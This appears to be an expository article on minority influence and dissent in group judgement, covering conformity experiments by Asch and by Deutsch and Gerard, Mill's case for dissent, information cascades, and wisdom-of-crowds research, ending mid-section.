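# Minority influence and nonconformity: how dissent preserves information in group judgement

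## What minority influence is and why disagreement can carry information

Minority influence is any change that a smaller faction of a group causes in what the larger faction says, believes or thinks about. Social psychologists have studied it since the late 1960s, often in groups that must reach a judgement together, and much of their work is about whether dissenters improve that judgement. "Majority" and "minority" refer here to the number of people holding a view, not to ethnic or social groups.

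A hiring panel of five is choosing between two finalists. The chair opens by saying that the first candidate was clearly stronger, and the next two speakers agree. The fourth member had rated the second candidate higher, but doubts that three colleagues could all have misread the interviews and adopts their view. The fifth noticed that one of the first candidate's referees avoided a question about deadlines, but raising it now would look like obstruction, so the fifth member agrees too. The panel is now unanimous. Someone reading the minutes could not recover the fourth member's original rating or the fifth member's observation, and could not tell whether all five had reached the same verdict independently.

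Both of the last two members conformed. *Conformity* means moving one's statement or belief towards that of the majority because it is the majority's. A member who changes sides because a colleague made a good argument has not conformed. The fifth member changed only their *public statement*, what a member tells the group, while the fourth also changed their *private judgement*, what a member believes. If the panel settled before it had used the information its members held, its agreement was a case of *premature convergence*.

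*Nonconformity*, not following the majority, takes two forms that observers can easily confuse. *Independence* is judging from one's own evidence whatever the majority says, and *anticonformity* is taking the opposite side because the majority is on the other one. *Dissent* is openly stating a judgement that differs from the majority's, for whatever reason. An independent member often agrees with everyone else, and that agreement is useful because it rests on a separate look at the candidates. An anticonformist's vote depends on the majority's as much as a conformist's does, so by itself it adds no evidence about who should get the job. The panel needs *informational diversity*, meaning statements that carry different evidence or different errors, so that pooling them adds knowledge. Five similar people may have a good deal of it if each telephoned a different referee, while five people of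 varied backgrounds have none if they all repeat the chair.

### Two reasons for going along

The usual account of why people conform comes from the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). *Normative influence* is pressure to meet the expectations of people whose approval one wants. *Informational influence* is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. The fifth panel member gave way to normative influence and the fourth to informational influence. The two usually occur together, which makes them hard to tell apart.

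Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them with 101 students at New York University. Each student had to say which of three lines matched a given line, an easy task, after learning the answers of other supposed participants. Students made two series of 18 judgements, and on 12 in each series the others unanimously gave a plainly wrong answer. Some students sat with three confederates of the experimenters and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw the other members' supposed answers as lights on a panel. The experimenters told a third set, also behind partitions, that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. In some versions the students wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's. The table gives the mean number of errors per student in the majority's direction.

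| Situation | No written answer | Wrote it down, unsigned, and kept the sheet | Wrote it down, signed it and handed it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 12.47 | not tried | not tried |

Students whose group could win a prize for accuracy made twice as many errors as students who were not offered one, even though every wrong answer counted against the group. Seven of the fifteen students in the prize condition spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the other members, and nobody in the comparison condition did. Wanting to be good group members made people less accurate, which hurt the group.

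Anonymity reduced errors less than one might expect. Students working alone make almost no errors at this task, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of the remaining average of 5.92 errors to informational influence, meaning that people took three matching answers as evidence. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't isolate informational influence, because many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. Each condition also had only 11 to 15 people.

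Writing first has a much larger effect and requires only a sheet of paper. The effect seems to depend partly on a sense that others might see the answer. When students wrote their answers on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial, errors in the anonymous situation fell only to 3.90.

The two kinds of influence call for different remedies. A secret ballot at the end of the meeting might reveal the doubt that the fifth member still holds. It would not recover the fourth member's original rating, because informational influence normally leads people to accept the group's view privately, as the OpenTextBC textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* explains. To preserve that rating, the panel would have had to collect it before anyone spoke. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that consensus is likely to be "an empty achievement" unless groups encourage members to express independent judgements.

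Their experiment adapted one by Solomon Asch, who had shown that people will often repeat a unanimous majority's obvious mistake. Asch described the work for a wide audience in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). For two decades the field mostly studied how majorities make people conform, according to the history in *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016). Serge Moscovici, working in France, asked instead how a person or school of thought with no authority or credibility ever convinces anybody. A minority is too small to offer acceptance or to make its view look right by numbers, so it should have neither kind of influence. Moscovici argued that a minority creates a conflict by holding its position consistently, and that others have to resolve this conflict, often privately. Charlan Nemeth, an American psychologist who had worked on the same problem, later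 shifted attention from whether the minority wins to how well people think after hearing it.

### Mill's argument for the silenced opinion

John Stuart Mill made the philosophical case for dissent in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), a century before the experiments. He was writing about whole societies that suppress opinions by law or by public intolerance. He held that all mankind would have no more right to silence one dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence mankind, because silencing an opinion robs the people who reject it even more than the people who hold it.

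Mill gave three reasons not to silence an opinion. First, it may be true, and people who suppress it assume that they can't be wrong because they feel certain. Second, it may be mostly wrong but contain some truth that the prevailing view leaves out, which Mill thought was the most common case. Third, even if the prevailing view is the whole truth, people need to hear it challenged to understand it. Without opponents, they keep believing it but forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means.

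The case of partial truth best explains how a dissenter can be wrong and still useful. Mill's example was Rousseau, whose attacks on civilised society shocked educated people in the eighteenth century. Mill judged that their opinions were nearer the truth than Rousseau's and contained much less error. But Rousseau supplied truths they lacked, about the worth of a simple life and the damage done by an artificial one.

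Mill accepted that people must act on their opinions without being infallible. He thought they could presume an opinion true because it had survived every chance to refute it, but not in order to prevent its refutation. A panel that hears the point about the referee and still hires the first candidate meets this standard. Mill also expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as mankind improved. He thought this was good on balance, though he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the vanished opponents.

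The argument includes no estimate of how often a dissenter has something to offer. Mill thought it "always probable", which is reasonable for a society that has generations to sort out its opinions, but a panel may have only an afternoon, and listening to dissenters takes up some of that time.

### When variety reduces error

For numerical judgements the value of disagreement can be worked out exactly. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their estimates are 85, 95 and 135. The average is 105, which misses by 5, so its squared error is 25. The three individual squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, and their average is 491.7. The variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean of 105, is 466.7. These numbers fit together:

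squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

25 = 491.7 − 466.7

The identity holds for any set of estimates, whether or not people made them independently. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from AI models, credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). In writing about human groups, it is better known as social scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. It works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Like Mill's Rousseau, the person who said 135 is much further from the truth than the others, but the group would do worse without that estimate. The average of 85 and 95 is 90, which has a squared error of 100 instead of 25.

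Nobre and Fontanari (2020) explain in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* that more variety does not guarantee less error, because the two terms on the right of the identity cannot change independently. Replacing 135 with 180 raises the variance to 1,816.7, but it raises the average squared error by more, to 2,216.7, so the group's squared error goes from 25 to 400. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a worse case, in which diversity a little more than triples and the group's error grows more than fortyfold.

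Nobre and Fontanari also looked for the supposed benefit of disagreement in data. They asked 105 students in São Paulo to guess the number of sweets in a jar, then drew 10,000 random subgroups at each of several sizes. The correlation between the diversity of a subgroup's guesses and its error was between −0.005 and 0.07, so the amount of disagreement in a group was practically useless for predicting its accuracy.

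The identity also applies when people converge. If all three estimators move to their mean of 105, the variance falls to zero and the average individual error drops from 491.7 to 25, but the group's error stays at 25. A group therefore loses no accuracy by agreeing on its own mean, so variety in the final answers is not good in itself.

However, real groups seldom give every member equal weight. Suppose the person who said 85 speaks first and the other two adopt that figure. The average individual error falls from 491.7 to 225, but the group's error rises from 25 to 225. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, prove that, in general, the change in individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. They re-examined 2,236 trials from six published papers and found that variance fell in 90% of them. In every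 one of those trials, individual error fell by more, or rose by less, than group error. This helps explain why it is so hard to argue people out of conforming, because the typical member who listens to the others becomes more accurate, even in some groups whose joint verdict gets worse.

### How many judges a panel really has

The second formula concerns the errors that judges share. Over many cases, according to Page, the expected squared error of an average has a part that comes from the judges' common bias, a part that comes from their individual scatter and shrinks as judges join, and a part that comes from the tendency of their errors to go together. If all n judges are equally variable and the errors of any two correlate at r, the last two parts combine into the variance of one judge multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent judges would give that variance divided by their number.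 So the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established the general point that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and Broomell and Budescu set out the formula for expert judges in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009). Its results are sobering. Twenty judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 20/6.7, or about 3. However many more join, the total can never pass 1/r, which here is 3.3.

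Copying raises r. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes from earlier experiments that when people can see one another's predictions, those predictions become more strongly correlated and the crowd's performance can suffer. If r rose from 0.1 to 0.6 on the hiring panel, its five members would be equivalent to 1.5 independent judges instead of 3.6.

Judges who are kept apart can still make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models decide whether one sentence follows from another without seeing each other's answers. Their errors still correlated at 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the same kinds of task are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent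 ones. This estimate is rough because it treats the human annotators as interchangeable.

A common bias is worse, because the formula does not account for it and extra judges do not reduce it. In another of Nobre and Fontanari's experiments, 139 students guessed the length of a paper strip, and their average guess was 1.8% too short. The same students guessed, on average, that a 784-page book had 561 pages, an error of 28.4%. Adding a thousand students with the same tendency to underestimate would not have brought the average closer, but adding someone who overestimated might have.

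### How dissent might help

The arithmetic gives dissent a value only when it brings evidence or errors that the majority does not already have. It treats a group as a set of numbers to average, however, and leaves out what members do to one another when they talk. Researchers credit dissent with several separate effects, some of which could occur even when the dissenter is mistaken:

- A person who deviates can break an *information cascade*, a sequence in which people rationally copy earlier choices, so that later choices reveal nothing new.
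- One open dissenter can free others to say what they already believe.
- A consistent minority can change the private judgement of people who go on siding with the majority in public, an effect called *conversion*.
- Hearing dissent can prompt *divergent thinking*, in which people consider several possibilities, including ones that nobody in the group has proposed.
- Disagreement can bring out facts that only one member holds, which matters most when the best answer depends on putting such facts together.
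- Persistent disagreement can keep an unpopular option under test until there is enough evidence to judge it.

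## How copying others hides what people know, and how a deviator reveals it

The fourth member of the hiring panel dropped a private rating because three colleagues had already agreed, which can be sensible for someone who wants the right verdict. Economists call it *herding* when many people make the same choice because they see others make it. In the extreme case, an *information cascade*, later choices reveal nothing new.

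### How a line of sensible people goes wrong

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used a model to show that a group can lose most of what its members know even if all of them reason correctly and care only about being right, not about fitting in or avoiding disapproval.

Suppose people take turns trying to choose the better of two drugs, A and B, which are equally likely to be better. Each person runs one private test, which is right two times in three, and hears the earlier choices but not the test results behind them. If the evidence is balanced, a person goes by their own test.

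The first person has only their own test to go on, so their choice shows everyone its result. The second choice is just as revealing, because the second person makes the same choice if the two tests agree and follows their own test if they conflict. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. If both are B, the third person knows that two tests favoured B. A contrary test would still leave the odds at two to one for B, so the third person chooses B whatever their own test shows. The fourth person can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third choice and also choose B regardless of their own test, as does everyone after them.

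In the following run of results, A is actually the better drug.

| Person | Own test | Earlier choices | Choice | What others learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none | B | The test showed B |
| 2 | B | 1 for B | B | The test showed B |
| 3 | A | 2 for B | B | Nothing |
| 4 | A | 3 for B | B | Nothing |
| 5 | A | 4 for B | B | Nothing |
| 6 | A | 5 for B | B | Nothing |

The six tests favour A by four to two, yet all six people choose B. If the same results had arrived in reverse order, all six would have chosen A.

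A line settles on the wrong drug one time in five. The first two tests are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they cancel and the next two people start again, so the line is four times as likely to settle on the right drug as on the wrong one. After ten choices, copying has begun in about 98% of lines, and adding more people does not improve the odds.

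A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong one time in three, so copying helps the people who do it. But it leaves most of the group's knowledge unused. If 101 people pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about three times in ten thousand.

The figure of one in five depends on how people handle ties. In the original paper, people toss a coin when tied, so a second choice that matches the first may reflect only the toss. With the same tests, a line then settles on the wrong drug two times in seven. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved a general result that depends less on such details. With any finite number of possible test results, and under mild conditions, copying is practically certain to start if the line is long enough.

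Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). In his model, people look for the one right point on a scale, and a near miss earns them nothing. Some of them have a hint, which is either exactly right or worthless, and they can't tell which. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that someone who sees another person pick a point has no reason to adjust that choice towards their own hint, because a compromise would almost certainly miss. The group may therefore settle on exactly the point that a worthless hint suggested.

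Who goes first can change how often the group is wrong. If the first person's test is very slightly better than everyone else's, and everyone knows it, a second person with a contrary test no longer faces a tie and defers. Everyone after that defers too, so the whole line relies on a single test and goes wrong one time in three instead of one in five. A chair who is a little better informed than the panel can do the same damage by speaking first. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted in order from least to most senior.

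### One person who follows their own evidence

A long line of copiers provides less evidence than it seems to. The sixth person in the table appears to have the support of five others, but all their choices rest on only two tests. New evidence therefore only has to outweigh those two tests, however many people have copied.

Suppose everybody knows that the seventh person follows their own test, whatever the others do. Their test points to A, so they choose A. The visible count is now six to one in favour of B, but B's lead in tests that others can infer, which is the lead that matters, has fallen from two tests to one. If the eighth person's test also points to A, the evidence is balanced and they choose A. If it points to B, they choose B. The eighth choice therefore reveals a test, which no choice since the second had done except the deviator's own.

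If the deviator's test was misleading and the majority was right, the line still returns to the better drug 14 times in 15, because most later tests point to it. If the majority was wrong, a deviation leads the line to the better drug 8 times in 15. Across all cases, adding one person known to be independent to a line that has just begun to copy reduces the chance that it finally settles on the wrong drug from 20% to 14.7%.

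That calculation includes cases where the independent person's test supports the majority. They then choose B like everybody else, and others learn from that choice too, because they now know of three tests in favour of B instead of two.

An anticonformist, by contrast, always opposes the majority. When the people before them have chosen B, they choose A whether their own test points to A or B, so anyone who knows of this habit learns nothing from the choice. The lead stays at two, and the next person copies as before.

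If the others mistake the anticonformist for an independent person, they infer a test in favour of A that may never have existed. The next person then thinks the lead is only one and goes back to relying on their own test. Although the anticonformist has supplied no evidence, the people who follow begin to supply theirs. In the drug example, this mistake reduces the long-run chance of error to 14.7%, exactly as a real independent would. A dissenter who knows nothing can therefore help a group whose members are hiding what they know, but only while people believe the dissenter has a reason. They will soon stop believing this of a member who objects to everything.

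Others learn from a deviation, then, to the extent that they understand how the deviator decides. Karamched, Stickler and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity Improves Speed and Accuracy in Social Networks*, found something similar in a model without a fixed order of speaking. Everyone gathers evidence privately and commits to an option once they have enough. Hasty people need little evidence, so they usually commit first and are often wrong. If the first choice is wrong, slightly fewer than half of the other hasty people follow it at once, and the rest hold back. Cautious people can compare how many follow with how many hold back, and in a large group the difference reveals the right answer. But they must know how hasty the others are. If they assume that everyone is as careful as they are, about half of the group follows a wrong first choice.

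### What the deviator pays

In the drug example, someone who joins a line of copiers is right four times in five. Someone who follows their own test instead is right two times in three, which lowers their accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. The next person in line gains nothing on average, but the gains grow for people further back, up to 5.3 points each. Their combined gains exceed the independent person's loss once five people have followed. If the last person in line deviates, no one is left to benefit, and a small panel may have too few people left for the gains to make up for the loss.

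Few people would volunteer for this if they thought only of their own record. Economists call the problem an information externality, because an informative choice benefits others and the chooser does not take that benefit into account. A choice that makes sense for the individual can therefore leave the group knowing less. The fourth panel member was probably more likely to be right after deferring, but the panel was worse informed as a result.

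Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that some people go their own way instead of copying others because they overrate their own information. When these people, whom the paper calls entrepreneurs, ignore the herd, others can see what they knew, even though they do not intend to inform anybody. They also make more mistakes than people who herd, and in the model they die more often.

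A group learns very little if it has no entrepreneurs, the overconfident people who act on their own information instead of copying others. But if everyone is an entrepreneur, nobody benefits from what the others know. The best proportion lies in between and, according to Bernardo and Welch, depends on the size of the group, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how accurate private information is. Overconfidence can persist in the long run because its benefit to the group can offset its harm to the individual. This explains how the trait could survive, but doesn't establish that human overconfidence arose this way.

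Even slight overconfidence is enough to help the group. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a second person who rates their own test slightly too highly. When that test contradicts the first choice, a well-calibrated person would be indifferent and might toss a coin. The overconfident person always follows the test, so the first two choices reveal both results. If everybody behaved like this, the drug line would go wrong one time in five instead of two times in seven. The bias does the individual almost no harm here, because both options are equally likely to be right. It becomes harmful when people overrate themselves so much that they ignore strong evidence from others.

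### Saying what the evidence was

All of this assumes that people can communicate only by choosing. If they can also report their evidence, much of the conflict disappears. In the table, the third person could choose B, the better bet for them, and add that their own test had pointed to A. The fourth person, whose test also pointed to A, would then know of two tests on each side and would choose A. The fifth and sixth would also choose A, and nobody would have had to make a choice they thought was worse.

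Bikhchandani and colleagues compared people who see only the choices made before them with people who see the earlier test results. Both groups make the same choices until copying starts. After that, people who see only choices never correct a mistake unless something disturbs the copying, whereas people who see test results go on learning, and a long enough run of contrary results changes what they choose. The fourth panel member could have gone along with the others and still revealed a different rating by saying, "I rated the second candidate higher, but I'm content to go with the rest of you."

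Letting people answer on a finer scale can also reveal what they know. The third person in the line, after two choices of B, should be 89% confident in B if their own test agrees and 67% confident if it does not. They vote B either way, but stating their confidence honestly would reveal their test result. More generally, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if people can adjust what they say or do continuously, and benefit from doing so, even a small piece of private evidence visibly changes what they say or do. Banerjee's model is an exception only because it gives no reward for a choice that is nearly right.

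A report of what someone knows is useful only if listeners believe it, and a person with an interest in the outcome may slant it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch focused on visible actions partly because people may find them more credible than words. Gathering evidence also takes effort, and in the theory Ma develops in *Studies on Social Learning and on Motivated Beliefs* (2018), people who can copy others have no incentive to gather their own. A panel member who expects to follow the chair, for example, might not read the applications. A survey of such people would uncover little because they have no evidence of their own to report.

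### What people do in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) was the first well-known test of the theory. Six people took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Before guessing, each person privately saw one ball drawn from that urn and heard all the earlier guesses. The ball's colour indicated the correct urn two times in three. The experimenters paid participants for correct guesses. Rational cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses leaned one way, which seemed to support the theory.

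But the participants copied less often than the theory predicts. When a person's ball contradicted an established cascade, they went with the ball more than a quarter of the time. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people copied for the reasons the theory gives, and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than correct probabilistic reasoning did. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated and extended the work with 227 people and judged that fewer than 10% could make the deductions involved.

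A line of six is also too short to show whether copying lasts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues used lines of 20 and 40 students in California in 2002 and 2003. Each student saw the colour of one ball and every earlier guess as it was made, all on a computer screen, and then guessed between two urns. The ball's colour matched the correct urn five times in nine in some sessions and six times in nine in others. Students earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one.

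Only 25 of the 322 lines began copying early and never stopped, though in theory virtually all of them should have. In the others, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, on average between three and seven and a half times per line, depending on the session. Unbroken cascades were much more common when the evidence was better. They occurred in 5 of 172 lines when balls were right five times in nine, in 20 of 150 when balls were right six times in nine, and, in one additional session, in 28 of 30 when balls were right three times in four. Deviators may be scarcest where people have fairly good information and can most easily agree.

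When a student broke a cascade, their own ball contradicted it 84% of the time. Later students therefore had good reason to treat a deviation as evidence, even though, unlike in the worked example, the deviators were not known to be independent.

When a wrong cascade broke, the line usually went back to the same mistake. Averaged over the four kinds of session, just over 21% of the wrong cascades that broke gave way to a correct one. Fewer than 6% of the correct cascades that broke gave way to a wrong one. Cascades late in a line were right more often than early ones.

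Students corrected wrong majorities less often than we would expect from the drug example. When each person's evidence is right two times in three, a deviation from a wrong majority should lead to the right answer 53% of the time. Among students with equally good evidence, it did so 30.5% of the time in lines of 20 and 20% of the time in lines of 40. One reason is that many students whose own ball agreed with the deviator still sided with the old majority. Among such students who guessed immediately after the deviation, about two-thirds did this in lines of 40 and about a third in lines of 20. They may have given the long run of identical guesses too much weight.

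Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled data from 13 experiments of this kind to measure how much money people lost by trusting themselves. When participants would have done better to follow the others against their own evidence, they earned 53% of the available money, hardly more than they would have earned by guessing at random. On average, they abandoned their own evidence only when the odds that it was misleading were higher than two to one, although doing so would have earned them more as soon as the odds passed even.

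Most participants behaved a little like Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs, in that they earned less than they could have but left more information for the people who chose after them. The strict form of the cascade model therefore describes laboratory behaviour poorly. The results also weaken the claim that groups need special dissenters to prevent permanent copying, at least where ordinary members have their own evidence and doubt other people's reasoning.

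The line-judging experiments of Asch and of Deutsch and Gerard give reason to doubt that people conform too little in general. The cascade experiments leave out approval and embarrassment almost completely, since participants sit apart and experimenters reward only correct guesses. There is also evidence of harmful copying outside the laboratory. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients on the waiting list had turned them down, and experiments in which financial professionals in Chicago followed others' mistaken choices instead of their own information.

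### When everyone estimates at once

Group members often each make an estimate, see what the others think and then can revise, instead of speaking one after another. Nobody is forced to copy a first speaker, and estimates on a continuous scale can carry a good deal of private information. But people may revise towards one another for reasons unrelated to the truth.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to answer factual questions about geography and crime five times each. Between rounds, some students saw all the others' answers, some saw only the average, and some saw neither. Among the students who saw either, answers converged but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate, so someone who saw only the final round could mistake their agreement for knowledge. As the range of answers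 narrowed, the truth was more often near its edge or outside it, and the students became more confident.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied in the same year that social influence had made individuals' estimates in these groups more accurate. Both findings can hold in the same data, as the earlier arithmetic of converging estimates showed. Exchanging estimates helps people who must each act on their own estimate, but it adds nothing for someone who wants to average them, and it makes the average look more certain.

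Becker, Brackbill and Centola, in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), showed that seeing others' answers can also make a group's average more accurate. They had 1,360 people answer estimation questions online, in groups of 40. In some groups, everyone saw the answers of the same number of others, so influence was equal. In others, everyone saw the answers of one central person. The average became more accurate in the groups with equal influence. In the groups with a central person, the result depended on that person's first estimate.

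The improvement with equal influence arose because accurate people tended to revise less. The three estimates used earlier, 85, 95 and 135 for a true value of 100, have a mean of 105. If the person who said 95 keeps that estimate while the other two move halfway to the mean, the estimates become 95, 95 and 120, and the new mean is 103.3. If everyone else instead moves halfway towards one central person, the mean becomes exactly 100 when that person said 95, but 120 when that person said 135. A stubborn person therefore helps a group when they are also accurate. In the groups of 40, stubbornness and accuracy went together on average, but they may not in a particular panel with one very stubborn member.

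In all three of these papers, people exchange numbers. People who talk can also exchange reasons, and this seems to change the result. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) had people answer questions alone and then agree on answers in groups of five. Among the 280 groups with complete data, averaging the agreed answers of a few groups gave better estimates than averaging the initial answers of many more individuals. This is evidence against a general rule that discussion destroys the wisdom of crowds. But the small groups deliberated separately, so one group's mistake could not spread to the rest.

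Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, looked at what such groups talk about. In the first of three studies, 500 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them by text chat in groups of four. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72, on a scale that makes different questions comparable. Averaging the members' first guesses would have given an average error of 1.18.

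Trained readers rated how far the members of each chat combined their first guesses, and how far they built a new estimate by splitting the question into parts and estimating those. The splitting method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The two approaches rarely occurred together. Groups that relied more on splitting the question made smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). Their members had not started with better guesses.

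In the second study, the researchers told half of 60 new groups to split the question up and the other half to share their first guesses and combine them however they liked. The groups that split the question made modestly smaller errors, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Their agreed answer beat 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% in the groups that combined guesses. In the third study, 80 people used the Fermi method in groups of four and another 80 used it alone. The method helped people working alone somewhat, but it helped groups more.

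One question was how many steps there are inside the Obelisk, a monument in Buenos Aires. In one chat, a member compared it to a 20-floor building, and another suggested ten steps per floor, which makes 200. Somebody objected that 15 per floor was closer, which makes 300. A fourth message called that too many, and they settled on 250. The real number is 206, so the objection moved this group away from the truth. But it gave the others a specific assumption they could check, which they wouldn't have had if the objector had only guessed 300.

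Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested whether the Fermi instructions worked by bringing more varied information into the chat. Their measure did not predict the groups' errors, but it was indirect, based on the language of the messages, and could have missed a small effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that discussion improves estimates only by collecting what people already know. In the drug example, the group can only reveal or hide what its members already know, but people estimating the steps in a monument can work out something none of them knew beforehand. Starr (2026), in *Groups Really Do Make Better Decisions*, reports the researchers' caution that they tested only numerical estimates. A panel choosing between two candidates may find its question harder to split up.

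## How one dissenter frees others to say what they think

Unlike the people in the cascade experiments, the students in Solomon Asch's experiments could easily see the right answer, but they found it hard to say aloud in front of people who had all just given a different one.

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the fullest account of the experiment, which Asch first reported in 1951. A male student came to a classroom for what he thought was a test of vision and found six to eight others waiting, all of them confederates. Everyone took turns calling out which of three lines matched a standard line, and the student answered second to last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all named the same wrong line, which was between three-quarters of an inch and an inch and three-quarters too long or too short. Asch had told them to speak firmly, but not to argue, stare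 at the student or act surprised at his answers.

The 123 students who faced a majority gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time on the 12 rounds in which the majority was wrong. Another 37 students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, and fewer than 1% of those answers were wrong.

| Wrong answers out of 12 | Number of students |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 1 to 3 | 35 |
| 4 to 7 | 24 |
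| 8 to 11 | 29 |
| All 12 | 6 |

Most answers were right, and just over half the students gave three wrong answers or fewer. Only 39 of the 123 sided with the majority on more than half the rounds. Asch concluded that what the students saw had influenced them more than what they heard.

Many people know the experiment as proof that people conform. Writers have used it to explain war crimes, eating disorders and football hooliganism, according to the British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance*. The society also describes how the psychologist Richard Griggs checked 20 textbooks. Sixteen mentioned that three-quarters of the students had followed the majority at least once, but none mentioned that 95% had defied it at least once.

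### What the students said afterwards

Asch's team interviewed each student straight after the experiment and found that doubt was common even among those who had resisted. Of the 54 students asked whether the others had made them doubt their accuracy, 70% said yes. Of the 47 asked about their eyesight, 40% had begun to distrust it. The students who never yielded were better at recovering from doubt. 87% of them said that when they disagreed with the group, they had felt sure a ruler would prove them right, compared with 41% of the students who had given 8 to 11 wrong answers.

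Some students who yielded had decided that so many people could not be wrong. Others worried about how they looked, like the one who "felt like a silly fool". Many had both worries, and one student was "sure they were wrong, but not sure I was right". Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* attributes most of the yielding to people who privately knew the answer and did not want to stand out. But in his 1951 report, Asch classified most of those who yielded as people who had concluded that they must be misreading the lines.

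Some students also suspected that the others were copying the first speaker. If so, seven answers might rest on a single look at the lines, as the choices in the drug example rested on two tests. This suspicion encouraged some independent students to keep giving their own answers. Others suspected the same thing but followed the majority anyway, so suspecting a cascade is not always enough to stop someone from following it.

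### Why unanimity matters more than numbers

Asch then varied the group to find out what gave the majority its power. The figures in the table come from his 1955 Scientific American article.

| What the student faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 opponent | 3.6% |
| 2 opponents | 13.6% |
| 3 opponents | 31.8% |
| 7 opponents | 37.1% |
| 15 opponents | 31.2% |
| A majority, plus a partner who answered correctly | About a quarter of the unanimous rate |
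| A majority, plus a dissenter whose answer was less wrong than theirs | About two-thirds of the unanimous rate |
| A majority, plus a dissenter whose answer was more wrong than theirs | 9% |

A unanimous group of three influenced students about as much as a unanimous group of fifteen, and much more than a larger group in which one member answered correctly. Students felt warmly towards the member who answered correctly and said he gave them confidence, but they denied that he was the reason for their independence.

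The partner both disagreed with the majority and gave the right answer, so Asch also tried dissenters who disagreed with the majority but gave a wrong answer. Each round had two wrong lines, one further from the standard than the other. When the majority chose the further line and the dissenter chose the closer one, students made about a third fewer errors, and most of their remaining errors matched the dissenter's. When the majority chose the closer line and the dissenter chose the further one, errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a correct partner.

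In both cases, the student still had to name a line that no one else had named in order to answer correctly. But hearing someone else disagree with the majority made this much easier, even when that person was further from the truth than the majority. Charlan Nemeth makes the same point in an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She says that the majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a challenge "liberates people" even if the challenger is wrong.

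The less extreme dissenter probably helped less because he offered a compromise. A student could give the dissenter's answer and move away from the majority without being alone. In real groups too, a dissenter who is nearly right may draw people to a new mistake instead of freeing them to give their own judgement.

Asch's finding that the pressure stops growing at about three people is less secure than his finding about unanimity. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, found only 16 studies that varied the size of a unanimous majority. Conformity levelled off in some of them and kept rising with each added person in others. Bond then compared 125 experiments that used Asch's line task. The effect of majority size depended on whether people answered publicly or privately, and on whether they met the majority face to face or only received its answers through a control panel. A single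 curve relating majority size to conformity is therefore unlikely to fit every group.

### Less fear, or weaker evidence?

A dissenter could free people by making disagreement less frightening, because someone else has already disagreed and will share any disapproval, or by making the majority look less reliable. The first would weaken what Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence, and the second what they called informational influence. A competent dissenter should help more than an incompetent one if people are weighing evidence, but competence should matter little if fear holds them back.

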